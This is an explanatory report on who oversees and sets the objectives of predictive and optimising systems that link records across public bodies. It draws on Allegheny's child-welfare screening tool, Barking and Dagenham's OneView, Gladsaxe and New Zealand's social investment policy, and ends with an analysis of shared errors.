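# Meaningful human oversight of AI systems that optimise across multiple institutions

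## What these systems are and how far they reach today

Public bodies keep separate records about the same people. A clinic holds diagnoses and missed appointments, a benefits office holds incomes and debts, and a police force or a jail holds arrests and bookings. Over roughly the past decade, some governments have joined these kinds of records and run statistical models on them to help officials decide whom to help, visit, check or supervise. A *cross-institution system* is an AI or statistical system whose data, recommendations or effects span two or more public bodies with separate legal duties. It uses *linked data*, which are records about the same person from different institutions, joined by an identifier or by matching. Its output is a *recommendation*, which is a score, flag, ranking or proposed action that a human or an institution may follow or reject.

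*Human oversight* means the arrangements by which people monitor, correct and stop a system. It is fairly easy to picture inside one office. It gets harder when one body, the *issuing institution*, runs the system and sends out a recommendation, and another, the *acting institution*, then makes a decision about a person. Neither may know enough to correct the other. How serious this is depends on what the systems do today. The documented ones share data or, at most, a score, which is less than the phrase "optimising across institutions" suggests. A single optimiser that allocates across health care, social services and criminal justice is still a plan or a thought experiment.

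### From separate records to one recommendation

Suppose a woman has attended a mental health clinic, owes rent to her council and has twice called the police to her flat. Each fact is in a separate database, and her surname may be spelled differently in one of them.

Before a system can work across institutions, someone has to match the records they hold on each person. Alfter (2020) explains in *Automating Society Report 2020* that in Denmark one personal number follows each resident through health care, social security, banking and education grants, so joining records is technically simple. Elsewhere, software compares names, addresses and dates of birth and treats records that agree closely enough as one person. It can mistake two people for one, or one person for two. *Critical analytics?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute's independent study of a London council's data platform, reports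 that council staff noted in 2020 that the platform did not always match household members accurately, particularly in hostels and in houses shared by several households. Many of the people such a platform is meant for probably live in these places.

The next step is choosing what to predict. Databases record events, such as a judge ordering a child's removal or someone applying to the council as homeless, but none has a field for "came to harm". The recorded event therefore serves as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the institution wants to know.

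A *model* here is a formula that turns facts about a person into an estimate of how likely the chosen event is. Software, rather than an analyst, usually sets the formula's weights. Analysts give the software several years of old cases and their outcomes, and it adjusts the weights until people who went on to experience the event tend to score higher than people who did not. The analysts hold back some of the old cases to test the formula on.

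The estimate for one person is that person's *score*, often on a simple scale such as 1 to 20. A *threshold* is the score at which, for example, a flag appears or a visit becomes the default. A *false positive* is a person the system flags but for whom the event never happens. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people who are heading for the event but also produces more false positives. Statistics alone can't determine where to set it, because that depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary visit. In September 2020, What Works for Children's Social Care, an English evidence centre, published results from models it had built with four local authorities. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the models on average missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong. If 100 children were at risk, such models would flag about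 50 children, 20 correctly and 30 wrongly, and miss the other 80 at risk.

Finally, the result goes to a *reviewer*, the official who sees the recommendation and can accept, change or reject it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an *override*. Presentation can affect the reviewer's decision. For example, a reviewer may respond differently to a number on a coloured bar than to a decision the software has already filled in.

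### Three designs

Systems that go through these steps can still differ a great deal in how tightly they bind institutions together.

1. *Separate models on shared data.* Several services pool their records and each gets its own prediction from the pool. Housing officers learn who may become homeless, and adult social care learns who may have a fall. Councils have put this design into use.
2. *One score for several institutions.* A single number about a person or family travels, so that a school, a social worker and a police officer might all consult it. The Allegheny tool, described below, goes part of the way: it condenses several institutions' records into one score, but only one office sees that score.
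3. *One optimiser.* Software chooses who gets which service, drawing on the budgets of several institutions at once, so as to raise a joint *objective*, the quantity the system is built to raise or lower. Across health, social services and justice this remains a proposal.

The optimiser differs from the other two by more than scale. In simplified form its task is to choose an allocation *a* that maximises

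Σₖ wₖ · Δₖ(a), subject to costⱼ(a) ≤ Bⱼ for every institution j,

where Δₖ(a) is the expected improvement in outcome k (fewer hospital days, say, or fewer evictions or arrests), wₖ is the weight that someone has attached to that outcome, and Bⱼ is the budget of institution j. A risk score does not supply Δ. One man may face a very high risk of hospital admission that no available service can lower, while a woman at middling risk avoids admission thanks to a handrail. To allocate well, the software would need estimates of what each service changes for each person, and none of the three systems described below was built to produce them. So the distance from today's tools to a joint optimiser is partly political, since somebody must set the weights, and partly scientific.

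Nobody has a complete count of the simpler designs, and the broadest survey of Britain is now several years old. For *The 'golden view'*, Dencik, Redden and colleagues (2019) sent 423 freedom-of-information requests to local authorities and partner agencies, received 328 responses, and identified 53 councils that used predictive analytics. They added 14 police forces from research by the campaign group Liberty. The council figure needs some care because their list includes not only profiling systems for child safeguarding but also mapping software and a tool that analyses sentiment on social media, which need not involve a judgement about any particular resident.

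### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The best-documented system is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, its Department of Human Services has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. For one large class of reports, which Pennsylvania calls general protective service referrals, the tool informs the county's choice between opening an investigation ("screen in") and dismissing the report ("screen out").

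A call screener takes the report, adds the other members of the household and checks the names against the county's data warehouse. The software then computes a score for every child on the referral and keeps the highest. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists the sources for version 2 as child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. Version 1 had also used public benefit records, but the developers dropped them because those records had changed over time and no longer matched the data behind the model. By July 2019 the county had moved to a third version, so the list may have changed again.

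Version 2 predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. Version 1 also had a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the same child again after a screen-out. The county abandoned that model, partly because a high score could reflect a custody dispute with frequent calls, and partly because initial reports are the most racially disproportionate stage of the process. The developers built version 2 using 82,211 records of children in referrals between 2010 and 2014, and fitted the model to part of the 45,801 that had led to an investigation. The software selected 126 of the 451 available variables. Given one random case that ended in removal and another that did not, the model ranks the first higher about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

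Scores run from 1 to 20, and each score covers five percent of the children in the reference data. Under the current rules (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household triggers a "high-risk protocol", and the software preselects an investigation. A score of 1 to 12 triggers a "low-risk protocol" if all the children are at least seven, and the software preselects dismissal. In both cases the screener sees the label instead of the score, and a supervisor can override the preselected decision. When neither protocol applies, the screener sees the score and decides freely.

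Small design choices have large effects on how many referrals each protocol covers. Three of the twenty score levels should cover 15 percent of children, yet under version 2 the high-risk protocol applied to 24 percent of referrals. One likely reason is that a family with several children takes the score of its highest-scoring child. The low-risk default has also widened since 2019, when it required a score below 11 and no child under twelve, and applied to only 4 percent of referrals. A county can make dismissal the default for more families by editing a rule, without changing the model.

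The tool's defaults are not binding. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the final decision agreed with an automatic screen-in for 61 percent of flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018. Once the county decides to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. This restriction is a deliberate safeguard against the shared-score design, but it could be removed. The tool's effects still span institutions because it draws on jail and health records, steers families towards an investigation, and measures risk by what judges later do.

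The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the tool as currently in use. The page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the developers built the tool to predict whether a child would be removed from home. They tested it against hospital records because they accepted that removal and harm do not always coincide.

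### OneView in Barking and Dagenham

OneView is the clearest case of separate models running on shared data. The London Borough of Barking and Dagenham, one of the most deprived local authorities in England, approved buying it from the consultancy EY in December 2018. Xantura, a private company, supplied the software. Researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute followed its early use between May and September 2020. They saw 49 data-sharing agreements covering 1,418 data elements from five departments: adult social care, children's social care, housing, revenue and benefits, and education. The elements ranged from rent arrears and school details to hospital admission dates and social workers' case notes.

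The platform matched names, addresses and dates of birth, replaced them with a coded identifier, and passed the joined records to several models. Some searched the free text of case notes for risk factors, using keywords and the tone of the writing. Others produced alerts about people at risk of a particular event in the next twelve months, such as homelessness, hospital admission or a move to a more intensive level of children's social care. Managers got dashboards, and frontline staff got the alerts and a written case summary.

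The council's first use of the predictive models was brief. It launched the homelessness model in July 2019 and some of the children's models that September. It paused the children's models in January 2020, then paused the homelessness and hospital models in April because of limited capacity and COVID-19. Most of the frontline children's staff the researchers interviewed did not value the summaries or the alerts. A simpler approach worked better during the pandemic, when staff filtered residents by visible risk factors to offer help. Staff found this useful partly because they could see why a name was on the list.

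That describes the system in 2020, and the council's chief executive writes in the study's foreword that the council has since changed its methodology and governance. Procurement records extend this account into 2025 and 2026. Contracts Finder (2023), a government register, lists a new contract worth £865,858 that the council gave Xantura in June 2023. In a later notice to possible suppliers, reproduced by the procurement site Stotles, the council describes custom-built predictive models that identify households at risk of homelessness or falls and refer them to officers through a case management tool. So OneView was in use in 2025 and linked social services to at least one health outcome. Judging by the 2020 agreements, it did not draw on police or court records.

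Its position after that is less certain. The council told suppliers on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, that it planned a successor to run from April 2026 to March 2029. It opened the competition in December 2025. In January 2026 it raised the weight of price in the award from 40 to 60 percent and cut the weight of quality from 50 to 30 percent (Find a Tender, 2025). These notices document a purchase in progress but do not establish that a successor is running.

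Whether OneView spans multiple institutions depends on the definition, since all five departments belong to one council. It crosses fewer legal boundaries than a system that joins a hospital, a council and a police force, but the boundaries between departments still matter to residents, who may tell a housing officer things they would not tell a children's social worker.

### Gladsaxe

People often cite Gladsaxe, a municipality of about 70,000 near Copenhagen, as a warning about scoring families. In the version that spread internationally, families would get points for events in different parts of their lives, and a high total would suggest a vulnerable child. Alfter, drawing on Danish press reports, gives 3,000 points for a parent's mental health problems, 1,000 for a missed medical appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dental appointment. Divorce would also add points.

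Kristensen (2022), in *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* ("Why the Gladsaxe model failed"), gives a different account. From municipal documents and 13 interviews, he concludes that the model was to be a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, rather than a points system. Staff had picked 44 possible risk indicators for children aged six and under, and planned to fit the tree to the records of every child of that age in the municipality. It would have produced a percentage risk for groups of children. A professional would then have looked at the data and either deleted the case or asked the family for consent to go further. If the family refused, the case would also have been deleted. The municipality never finished the model or used it on a family.

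Kristensen had better access, but everyone he interviewed worked for or governed the municipality and had reason to play down the points. The two accounts may also describe the model at different times, since the director responsible told Kristensen that it changed during development. Either way, the published point values are not evidence of how any Danish family was treated.

The accounts also differ on why the project ended. Alfter writes that the data protection authorities refused permission in 2019. In Kristensen's chronology, Gladsaxe asked for an exemption to combine data across its departments, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and the Interior refused in December 2017 while holding out hope of a general change in the law. Press criticism began in early 2018, and the new data protection act that May did not remove the legal obstacle. In December 2018, thieves took four computers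 from the town hall, one of which held about 20,000 personal identity numbers. The theft had no direct connection with the project, but a governing party withdrew its support within days, and the steering group shelved the work in January 2019.

After the project ended, the idea continued in a later Danish tool, Decision Support, which aims to help caseworkers recognise children at heightened risk of maltreatment. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter (2022), the research centre behind the tool, dropped its plan to try it on real cases. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), however, write that the tool was adopted and object that it had not been formally evaluated. It is therefore unclear how far caseworkers rely on it.

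### The case for linking

Gladsaxe is partly a story of overreach, but the municipality was responding to a real failure. In 2016 its family department found that it often did not identify children in distress until they were between eight and twelve. A review of the files showed that different departments had noticed signs earlier, but nobody had put them together. Similarly, English officials told the Ada Lovelace Institute that reviews after a child's death or serious injury often find that agencies failed to share information or to identify a risk. If a missed appointment, a school absence and rent arrears each look minor to the department that records them, only someone who can see all three has a chance of acting in time.

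Connecting services' records also has a more everyday justification. One service after another may assess a family in difficulty, asking the same questions each time, while staff search through systems that do not connect. Barking and Dagenham's chief executive credits OneView with saving hundreds of hours of staff time a month. That is the council's own figure, but it is plausible that connecting records saves time, even without any prediction.

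Both arguments support joining up services, but they may not support using a model to do it. Since 2016 Gladsaxe has also had a team of human family coordinators, who arrange the municipality's different services around each family. *Helhedsindsats for udsatte familier*, an evaluation by Hjelmar, Jakobsen and colleagues, found that 80 percent of the families judged that they had come closer to their goals, according to DKNyt's *Helhedsindsats overfor udsatte giver pote i Gladsaxe*. The Dutch Care and Safety Houses likewise rely on professionals who discuss shared cases. The families' judgements do not prove that the coordination worked, and coordinators help people whom the municipality has already found, so they do not address the complaint about the children nobody noticed.

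Allegheny provides the stronger argument for a model. Its screeners could already look up records from other sectors before 2016, but the office made more than 80 decisions a day and they could not make sense of the records in time. The county says they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" seems to mean the tool's own score, calculated retrospectively, so the comparison partly assumes what it is meant to show. The county also reports that screeners were inconsistent with one another, and that finding does not depend on the same assumption.

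The evidence on whether accuracy requires data from several institutions is thin and mixed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that a model California researchers built from child protection records alone still beat the manual checklist. Of the children the model placed in its top group, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group from the checklist. This result suggests that much of the gain comes from using a model, and that linking records across institutions may add little. Private suppliers, by contrast, criticised the English models that performed poorly for using too narrow a range of data. A direct test would fit the same model with and without the other institutions' records and compare the errors. That comparison should come before any claim that linking is necessary, because linking reduces people's privacy.

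The last argument, about money, is the one that leads towards using an optimiser. Prevention often costs one agency money and saves money for another. If a council pays for handrails and home visits to prevent falls, the hospital has fewer admissions and keeps the saving. Agencies that look after only their own accounts will therefore spend too little on prevention. Linked data can make the saving visible, which helps finance directors negotiate, but it does not transfer money between their budgets. A pooled budget could do that without a model. An optimiser with authority over several budgets could also do it in principle, but someone would first have to specify how to weigh different outcomes, such as how many days in hospital count as equal to one eviction.

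## What the system is told to achieve, and who decides

People have to settle several things before the software handles any cases, including how many hospital days count as much as one eviction. Suppose a council offers home visits to frail residents. Its objective might be to increase healthy years of life. The *target variable* is the recorded event or number that the model learns to predict, such as an emergency admission in the next twelve months. It is often a proxy for the objective. If the objective has several parts, a *weight* sets how much each part counts relative to the others. A *constraint* is a limit that no allocation may break, even if breaking it would improve the result. Budgets, staff numbers and legal rules are constraints.

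Different people may make these choices, and some may not realise that they are making policy. A director writes the purpose into a strategy, and an analyst then picks the target variable, perhaps because the database already has a column for it. In *Bridging the gap*, a review of machine learning in public administration, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024) argue that the choice of target is often a policy choice, with effects too large to leave to developers alone. One of their examples is the US tax authority, which audits low-income taxpayers disproportionately although people with high incomes misreport more. Changing only the model's target, from the likelihood that a return misstates income to the amount misstated, would distribute audits much more equitably, even with no fairness rule added.

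### One place, two people

The effect of a weight is easiest to see in an invented case. One support place is free and two people could use it. Person A would gain 0.6 healthy years and save the state 5,000. Person B would gain 0.1 healthy years and save the state 40,000. If *w* is the money value of one healthy year, the place is worth

0.6*w* + 5,000 if it goes to A, and 0.1*w* + 40,000 if it goes to B.

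A comes first only if 0.5*w* is greater than 35,000, which means that *w* must exceed 70,000.

| Value of a healthy year (*w*) | Worth of helping A | Worth of helping B | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 40,000 | B |
| 30,000 | 23,000 | 43,000 | B |
| 70,000 | 47,000 | 47,000 | tie |
| 100,000 | 65,000 | 50,000 | A |

The table would look the same even if all four estimates about A and B were perfectly accurate, so more research on A and B cannot show whether *w* should be 30,000 or 100,000. An economist could report what people are willing to pay for a year of health, and a finance ministry could supply the figure it uses for road safety, but adopting either figure is still a decision about how far B's savings may count against A's health. That decision is political, because reasonable people disagree about it and some of them lose by it. Leaving health out of the objective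 is also a political choice, because it sets *w* to zero and B then wins however much health A would gain.

Choices that look purely technical can change the ranking, just as a weight can. If analysts count savings over ten years instead of thirty, B's 40,000 might shrink to 15,000, and A would then come first at any *w* above 20,000. If they revise A's expected gain from 0.6 to 0.4 healthy years, the threshold rises to about 117,000. Somebody also decides how many places there are. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that an organisation might serve its goals better by adding resources than by changing who gets the existing ones. An optimiser can't recommend adding a second place if it is set up to treat the number as fixed at one.

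The official who reviews the recommendation usually won't know who set *w*, when, or on what authority. She sees that B is recommended, and she may know facts about B that the software lacks, but her screen doesn't show the weight, and reviewing cases one at a time doesn't change it. The Stats NZ *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018), for which 14 New Zealand agencies described their own use of algorithms, concluded that humans review and make almost all significant decisions. That could be true even if none of those humans had any say over what the algorithms were for.

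### Missing the goal, or reaching the wrong one

An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a system has failed at its goal or achieved a goal that the affected people do not share. The best-known case of a misleading proxy could be either.

A 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, recounted by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, showed that a model can significantly underestimate Black patients' risk scores when it uses expected health care cost as a proxy for need of care. This happens because Black patients generate less medical spending than white patients with similar needs. Researchers have since described similar problems in bail prediction and lending.

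Even accurate predictions of cost can be a poor guide to need, as an invented example shows. Two women are equally ill, and each needs care worth 10,000 a year. One receives all of it. The other lives far from a clinic and cannot take time off work, so she receives care worth 6,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives them scores of 10,000 and 6,000. If extra help starts at a score of 8,000, only the woman who already receives full care gets it. Collecting more data of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

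Whether this model has failed depends on who asked for it. If a hospital wanted to find its sickest patients, the model has failed. If an insurer wanted to forecast its bills, the model worked, and the second woman lost out because of a goal she never shared. Showing the results to the people who set the goal is one way to tell these cases apart. If they call the results a mistake, analysts can look for a better proxy and check it against outside records, as the Allegheny developers did with hospital data. If the people who set the goal are content but the people affected are not, a more accurate model is worse for those affected. That disagreement is about the goal, and analysts have no special standing to settle it.

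Public bodies have particular trouble with proxies because these often record what an institution did rather than what happened to a person. Admission to intensive care depends partly on how many beds are free, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. The Allegheny tool's target, a court-ordered removal, depends on what courts decide. A joint objective made of hospital days, evictions and arrests would add up three institutions' responses, so a health service would appear to improve its part of the total by turning people away.

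Narrow targets cause a related problem called *omitted-payoff bias*, in which the model optimises for one of the institution's aims and leaves out others that matter as much. A welfare agency may want low costs and fair decisions, but cost is much easier to put in a formula. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues warn that the omission does most damage when officials rely heavily on the model and have few chances to consider the other aims themselves.

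### Whether predicting risk helps anyone

Even if everyone accepts the goal and the proxy is sound, the people at high risk aren't necessarily the ones to help. Employment offices often direct support to job seekers with a high risk of long-term unemployment. They may believe that early help works best for these people, or that people in a worse position deserve more help, whatever the effect. An office needs estimates of what difference support makes if it holds the first view, and a measure of need if it holds the second. A risk score can be mistaken for either, so the office may never notice that it hasn't chosen between the two views.

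The two views lead to the same choices only if the people at highest risk are also the people whom the service helps most. To find out, analysts would have to estimate *counterfactual outcomes*, meaning what would happen to the same person with the service and without it, but nobody ever observes both. If an office used to give its best programme to the people it worried about most, and the programme worked, its records will show that they found jobs. A model trained on those records will underestimate their risk once the support goes elsewhere. Comparing volunteers with everyone else can also mislead, since students who sign up for free tutoring may have more support at home and would have done better anyway. Randomised trials avoid both problems, but Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that cost and ethics often rule them out in public services.

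The existing trials and comparisons give mixed results. In the most favourable one that Liu and colleagues describe, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, a large gain for a public institution. But the trial tested the advice and predictions together, so the result supports the combination and cannot show how much the predictions contributed. An observational study of Wisconsin's statewide warning system for school dropout suggested that it had little or no effect. A tool for employment offices came closer to what an optimiser would require, because it recommended the programme with the largest estimated benefit for each job seeker. A pilot randomised which caseworkers had access to the tool, but they largely ignored its advice, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether the advice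 was good.

Results from hospitals and courts are also mixed. One widely used warning model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67 percent of the patients who had it while raising alerts on 18 percent of all patients. Deaths fell after a hospital introduced a different sepsis system, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. New Jersey's pretrial detention fell by 67 percent after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment, but Liu and colleagues caution that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of the wider reforms that often accompany them.

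*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, goes further, and Liu and colleagues cite it as an argument against the legitimacy of predictive optimisation where decisions have serious consequences for people. Legitimacy is separate from effectiveness, since a tool could improve average outcomes even though nobody with authority had chosen its goal, or could have a properly chosen goal and no effect. The evidence above still bears on legitimacy, because institutions usually justify a loss of privacy or discretion by the good it will do, and nobody has shown that most of these tools do any.

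### New Zealand and the measure of future cost

New Zealand is the clearest example of a government choosing a measure that spans institutions and then arguing about it in public. From 2011, governments led by the National Party developed what they called an investment approach to welfare. Actuaries at Taylor Fry estimated the *forward liability*, the projected future cost to the state of current benefit recipients. According to *Forward liability and welfare reform in New Zealand*, the head of the Treasury, Gabriel Makhlouf, suggested in a November 2012 speech that the approach would get people back into work, reduce poverty and raise living standards.

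The measure tracks none of these directly. The liability falls when a claimant finds a steady job, but also when a claimant gives up after a sanction and moves in with relatives. On a purely fiscal measure, the two outcomes are equally good if they save the same amount, as in the support-place example with *w* at zero. *Social investment is back*, an article by Eileen Joy reposted on johansen.se, reports that Bill English, the deputy prime minister, said the calculations would identify which beneficiary was going to cost the most. The answer was single parents, and the interventions that followed included giving an approved mentor control of their money. Some single parents may have welcomed the help, but they were prioritised because of what they might cost, not because they had asked for help or needed it most.

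Ministers had other aims besides the liability, so a fairer description is the "apparent primacy" of fiscal outcomes over social ones, which is how Baker and Cooper put it in a commentary on the period from 2011 to 2017.

In the same years the Ministry of Social Development worked on a model of child maltreatment with researchers at the University of Auckland, led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who also helped to develop the Allegheny tool. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022), a teaching case based partly on interviews with the minister and the ministry's chief executive, describes the project. The researchers used records of 57,986 children whose families had received a benefit. They cut 224 variables to 132, including the criminal records of caregivers and their partners, and their model ranked children about as accurately as the Allegheny model. The target was a finding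 of substantiated maltreatment by the age of five, which applied to about one child in eight in the data. Officials also spoke of finding "million-dollar kids", a phrase that conflates children who will suffer with children who will be expensive, though they are not always the same children.

In November 2014 the ministry sent its new minister, Anne Tolley, a briefing that proposed a two-year observational study. The ministry would calculate scores at birth, then watch whether the children with high scores came to harm. *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, McLean's newspaper report based on official documents, puts the number of babies at 60,000. Tolley understood the plan to mean withholding help from children at risk. She wrote on the briefing, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", and ordered the work to stop. She later had the document released with her notes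 on it.

She had misread the plan, as the ministry did not intend to withhold anything. Tim Dare, the ethicist who had reviewed the model, objected that the children would have received the same services as they would have without a study. The Ministry of Social Development's *Predictive modelling questions and answers* confirms that no trial had begun and that all work so far had been research. Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* reports that the ministry was separately testing whether the model could help social workers when someone reported a concern about a child.

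Dare was right about the study, but it would have measured only whether the predictions came true, which could not have answered the minister's deeper objections. Tolley told Bukowitz and O'Loughlin that she had also wondered what officials would do with a high score, and whether they would knock on a door and tell the family it had a propensity for violence. Nevil Pierse, a statistician who reviewed the study, thought it would do nothing about the causes of abuse. The chief executive, Brendan Boyle, concluded that the ministry should have built up the minister's understanding gradually and planned a route to public consultation. The ministry had taken care to commission three ethical reviews and three further reviews of the main one, but it had put much less work into finding out whether the families concerned wanted the system.

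The episode is evidence both for and against political control of objectives. An elected minister could stop a cross-institution system simply by refusing it, which most reviewers cannot do. But she acted on a misunderstanding, and her refusal ended the model rather than correcting it. It was replaced by teams of officials from social development, education and justice, who were to combine the agencies' information without the algorithm.

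The approach has since returned in a different form. In a 2025 speech that Scoop published, Nicola Willis, the minister for social investment, announced a Social Investment Fund of 190 million New Zealand dollars. By January 2026 the total was more than 290 million over four years, according to *Our Impact 2024-25* (2026) from the Social Investment Agency, which runs the fund. The fund pays organisations to support particular groups. The first were children with a parent who is or was recently in prison, children of parents who had been in state care, and children suspended or stood down from school at the age of 12 or younger. Ministers choose the groups after officials advise them on possible improvements in outcomes and reductions in future costs to the Crown. A panel of government and social sector leaders selected the organisations, RNZ reported. The fund uses linked data and forecasts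 to direct budgets, and does not use an optimiser to rank individual children.

Cost still counts for a great deal. The Social Investment Agency's *Social Investment Fund Quarterly Update* (2026) estimates that outcomes for a group must shift by 6 to 10 percent for the investment to break even, counting only savings up to the age of 25. The agency's "initial and tentative" estimate of the actual shift is 15 percent. If savings rise in proportion, that would return between 1.50 and 2.50 dollars for each dollar spent. This figure excludes any improvement in a child's life that doesn't save money. It also excludes savings after 25, so it favours problems that become expensive early, though the agency acknowledges that further benefits are likely after that age. The update names better outcomes and lower costs as the two grounds for choosing a group but does not specify their relative weight,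 so ministers in effect set *w* each time they choose, without having to state it.

A newer part of the programme moves some decisions from ministers to local groups, which will design services using a pooled budget from several agencies. The New Zealand Government's *Communities to design local social services* (2026) names the first three areas, chosen from 49 applications. In Porirua, the local group's priorities are secure housing, healthy food and less harm to families from drugs. The government says it will contract for outcomes such as fewer people on the Jobseeker benefit, better school results, better health, and fewer offenders and victims of crime. These lists overlap only in part. If a year's work gives families stable homes but leaves Jobseeker numbers unchanged, someone will have to decide whether it succeeded. The plans for holding the groups to account have not yet been written.

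It is also unclear who will be responsible for the contract on the government's side. *New Zealand’s PM Luxon faces deadline in finance minister search* (The Straits Times) reports that Willis lost her seat in the November 2026 election. The final count left the governing coalition one seat short of a majority, according to *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026), and a caretaker government cannot normally take significant decisions alone. A new minister could change the groups, the outcomes or the age at which savings stop counting. Voters could at least see those changes, whereas they might not see a change to a weight inside a supplier's software.

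### One ranking, several duties

New Zealand's ministers can avoid stating a weight because they choose among a few groups by judgement. A joint optimiser of the kind that remains a proposal could not. This leads to an argument that such a system would be objectionable however well it worked:

1. To allocate scarce help across institutions, an optimiser needs one ranking of the possible allocations.
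2. Health, welfare and justice bodies owe different duties to the same person.
3. When those duties call for different actions, one ranking has to put one action above the others.
4. Any single ranking therefore subordinates some duties to others.

Suppose a man has just left prison, has severe depression and qualifies for a disability benefit. His doctor owes him treatment that suits his illness. The probation service owes the court and the public proper supervision. The benefits office owes him his money once he meets the conditions, whether or not the payment improves anything. Suppose also that the joint objective counts hospital days, employment and arrests, and that the data suggest he is less likely to be arrested if the office withholds his benefit until he attends supervision. With a large enough weight on arrests, the optimiser will recommend withholding it. The calculation leaves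 out the duty to pay him altogether, because an entitlement is not an outcome that one can have more or less of.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues explain that developers can combine several aims into one formula, much as a cost-benefit analysis expresses everything in money. But critics of cost-benefit analysis object that some aims have no common unit.

The argument holds for a joint optimiser, but its conclusion is weaker than it seems. It does not apply to separate models on shared data, since each institution can keep its own ranking. Duties also often agree. If treatment, income and supervision all favour finding the man a flat, recommending one subordinates none of them. When duties do conflict, one has to give way under any arrangement, because the man either gets his money this week or doesn't. The optimiser changes who settles the conflict. At present each body can point to a statute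 and has some power to refuse. Under a joint objective, the people who set the weights settle the conflict in advance for everyone.

Defenders can answer, largely correctly, that officials already make these trade-offs unseen. Liu and colleagues cite research by Johnson and Zhang on American housing vouchers, where the priority categories were a loose mix of old ideas about the "deserving poor", preference for local people, and concern for health, and no one had derived them from a stated goal. Separate institutions can also fail a person without anyone deciding to. Tolley recalled seeing one woman's dealings with agencies laid out on notes around a room. She had left a violent husband and met one agency after another for a month, and she still had no house. If the weights given to competing aims were written down, critics could at least challenge them.

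That is a good reason to write weights down, which institutions could do without a joint optimiser, but a weaker reason to have only one set. When a hundred officials trade duties off differently, the results are inconsistent, but a person refused by one may succeed with another, and a bad habit in one office affects only the people it deals with. With a single set, a wrong weight affects everybody. Written weights may also not be public. If they are in a confidential contract, the trade-off is as hidden as before and much more uniform.

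A more technical reply is to turn the duties into constraints. The designers could forbid any allocation that withholds a benefit from someone who meets the conditions, and the system could then make no exception, however large the saving on arrests. This works for the man leaving prison, and it is probably the best protection available for duties that amount to a yes-or-no rule about recorded facts. But many duties are vaguer, such as a duty to take reasonable care or to act in a child's best interests, and require a judgement about the particular case. A designer who turns such a duty into a rule makes that judgement before the case arises.

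Constraints can also conflict. Imagine ten supported flats, seven people to whom housing law guarantees one, and six to whom the health service owes one. If two people are in both groups, eleven people are owed a flat. No allocation satisfies every constraint, so the designers must choose which to relax, which means ranking duties again. A well-built system would instead stop and report that the institutions have promised more than they can deliver. That would be more useful than a ranking, provided the report reached someone who could pay for another flat. Constraints protect only what somebody thought to list, and the weights determine everything else.

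The most ambitious reply is that AI could be held to a statutory mission more closely than staff are, because software lacks officials' careers, habits and opinions, and its instructions can be inspected. Liu and colleagues note that front-line staff who disagree with a reform may simply ignore the tool that implements it. Caputo (2026) makes a related argument about American federal agencies in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. He argues that courts and legislators have long struggled to follow expert reasoning and have settled for checking that agencies followed procedure, but that AI could help them find and test the assumptions behind a decision. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier for each system, recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. That would be an obvious place to record *w* and the name of whoever chose it.

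Caputo regards this much as feasible with current technology, given testing and safeguards, and treats fuller checking of whether decisions are right in substance as more speculative. Even with that fuller checking, a system can be faithful to its mission only if it has one. A benefits office has a statute, and software might follow it more faithfully than a tired caseworker does. A system that spans a benefits office, a hospital and a probation service has three statutes, and it cannot fully follow all of them where they conflict. A legislature could pass a fourth that ranks the others, and the joint objective would then be set by a body entitled to set it. Until one does, the reply better supports giving each institution its own system, held to its own law, and sending their disagreements to people with the authority to settle them. That arrangement would give up some of the savings that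 made a joint optimiser attractive.

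## How a shared system spreads errors and drifts from its purpose

When several institutions act on one score, a single mistake affects all of them at once, whereas separate systems would each make their own mistakes. Over time, records of contact with one agency can also raise a person's score at another, and agencies that know how the system measures them may start working to improve those measurements rather than to serve the system's purpose. Most research on shared errors comes from hiring, so it is unclear how well it applies to public services.

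### One mistake in three offices

If three agencies each wrongly flag 10 percent of the same 1,000 people, whom none has good reason to flag, and their errors are independent, each person has a 72.9 percent chance (0.9³) of escaping all three. About 271 people then get at least one wrong flag, but only about one person gets three. If the agencies share one score, all three wrongly flag the same 100 people and nobody else.

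| Wrong flags per person | People, three independent systems | People, one shared score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |

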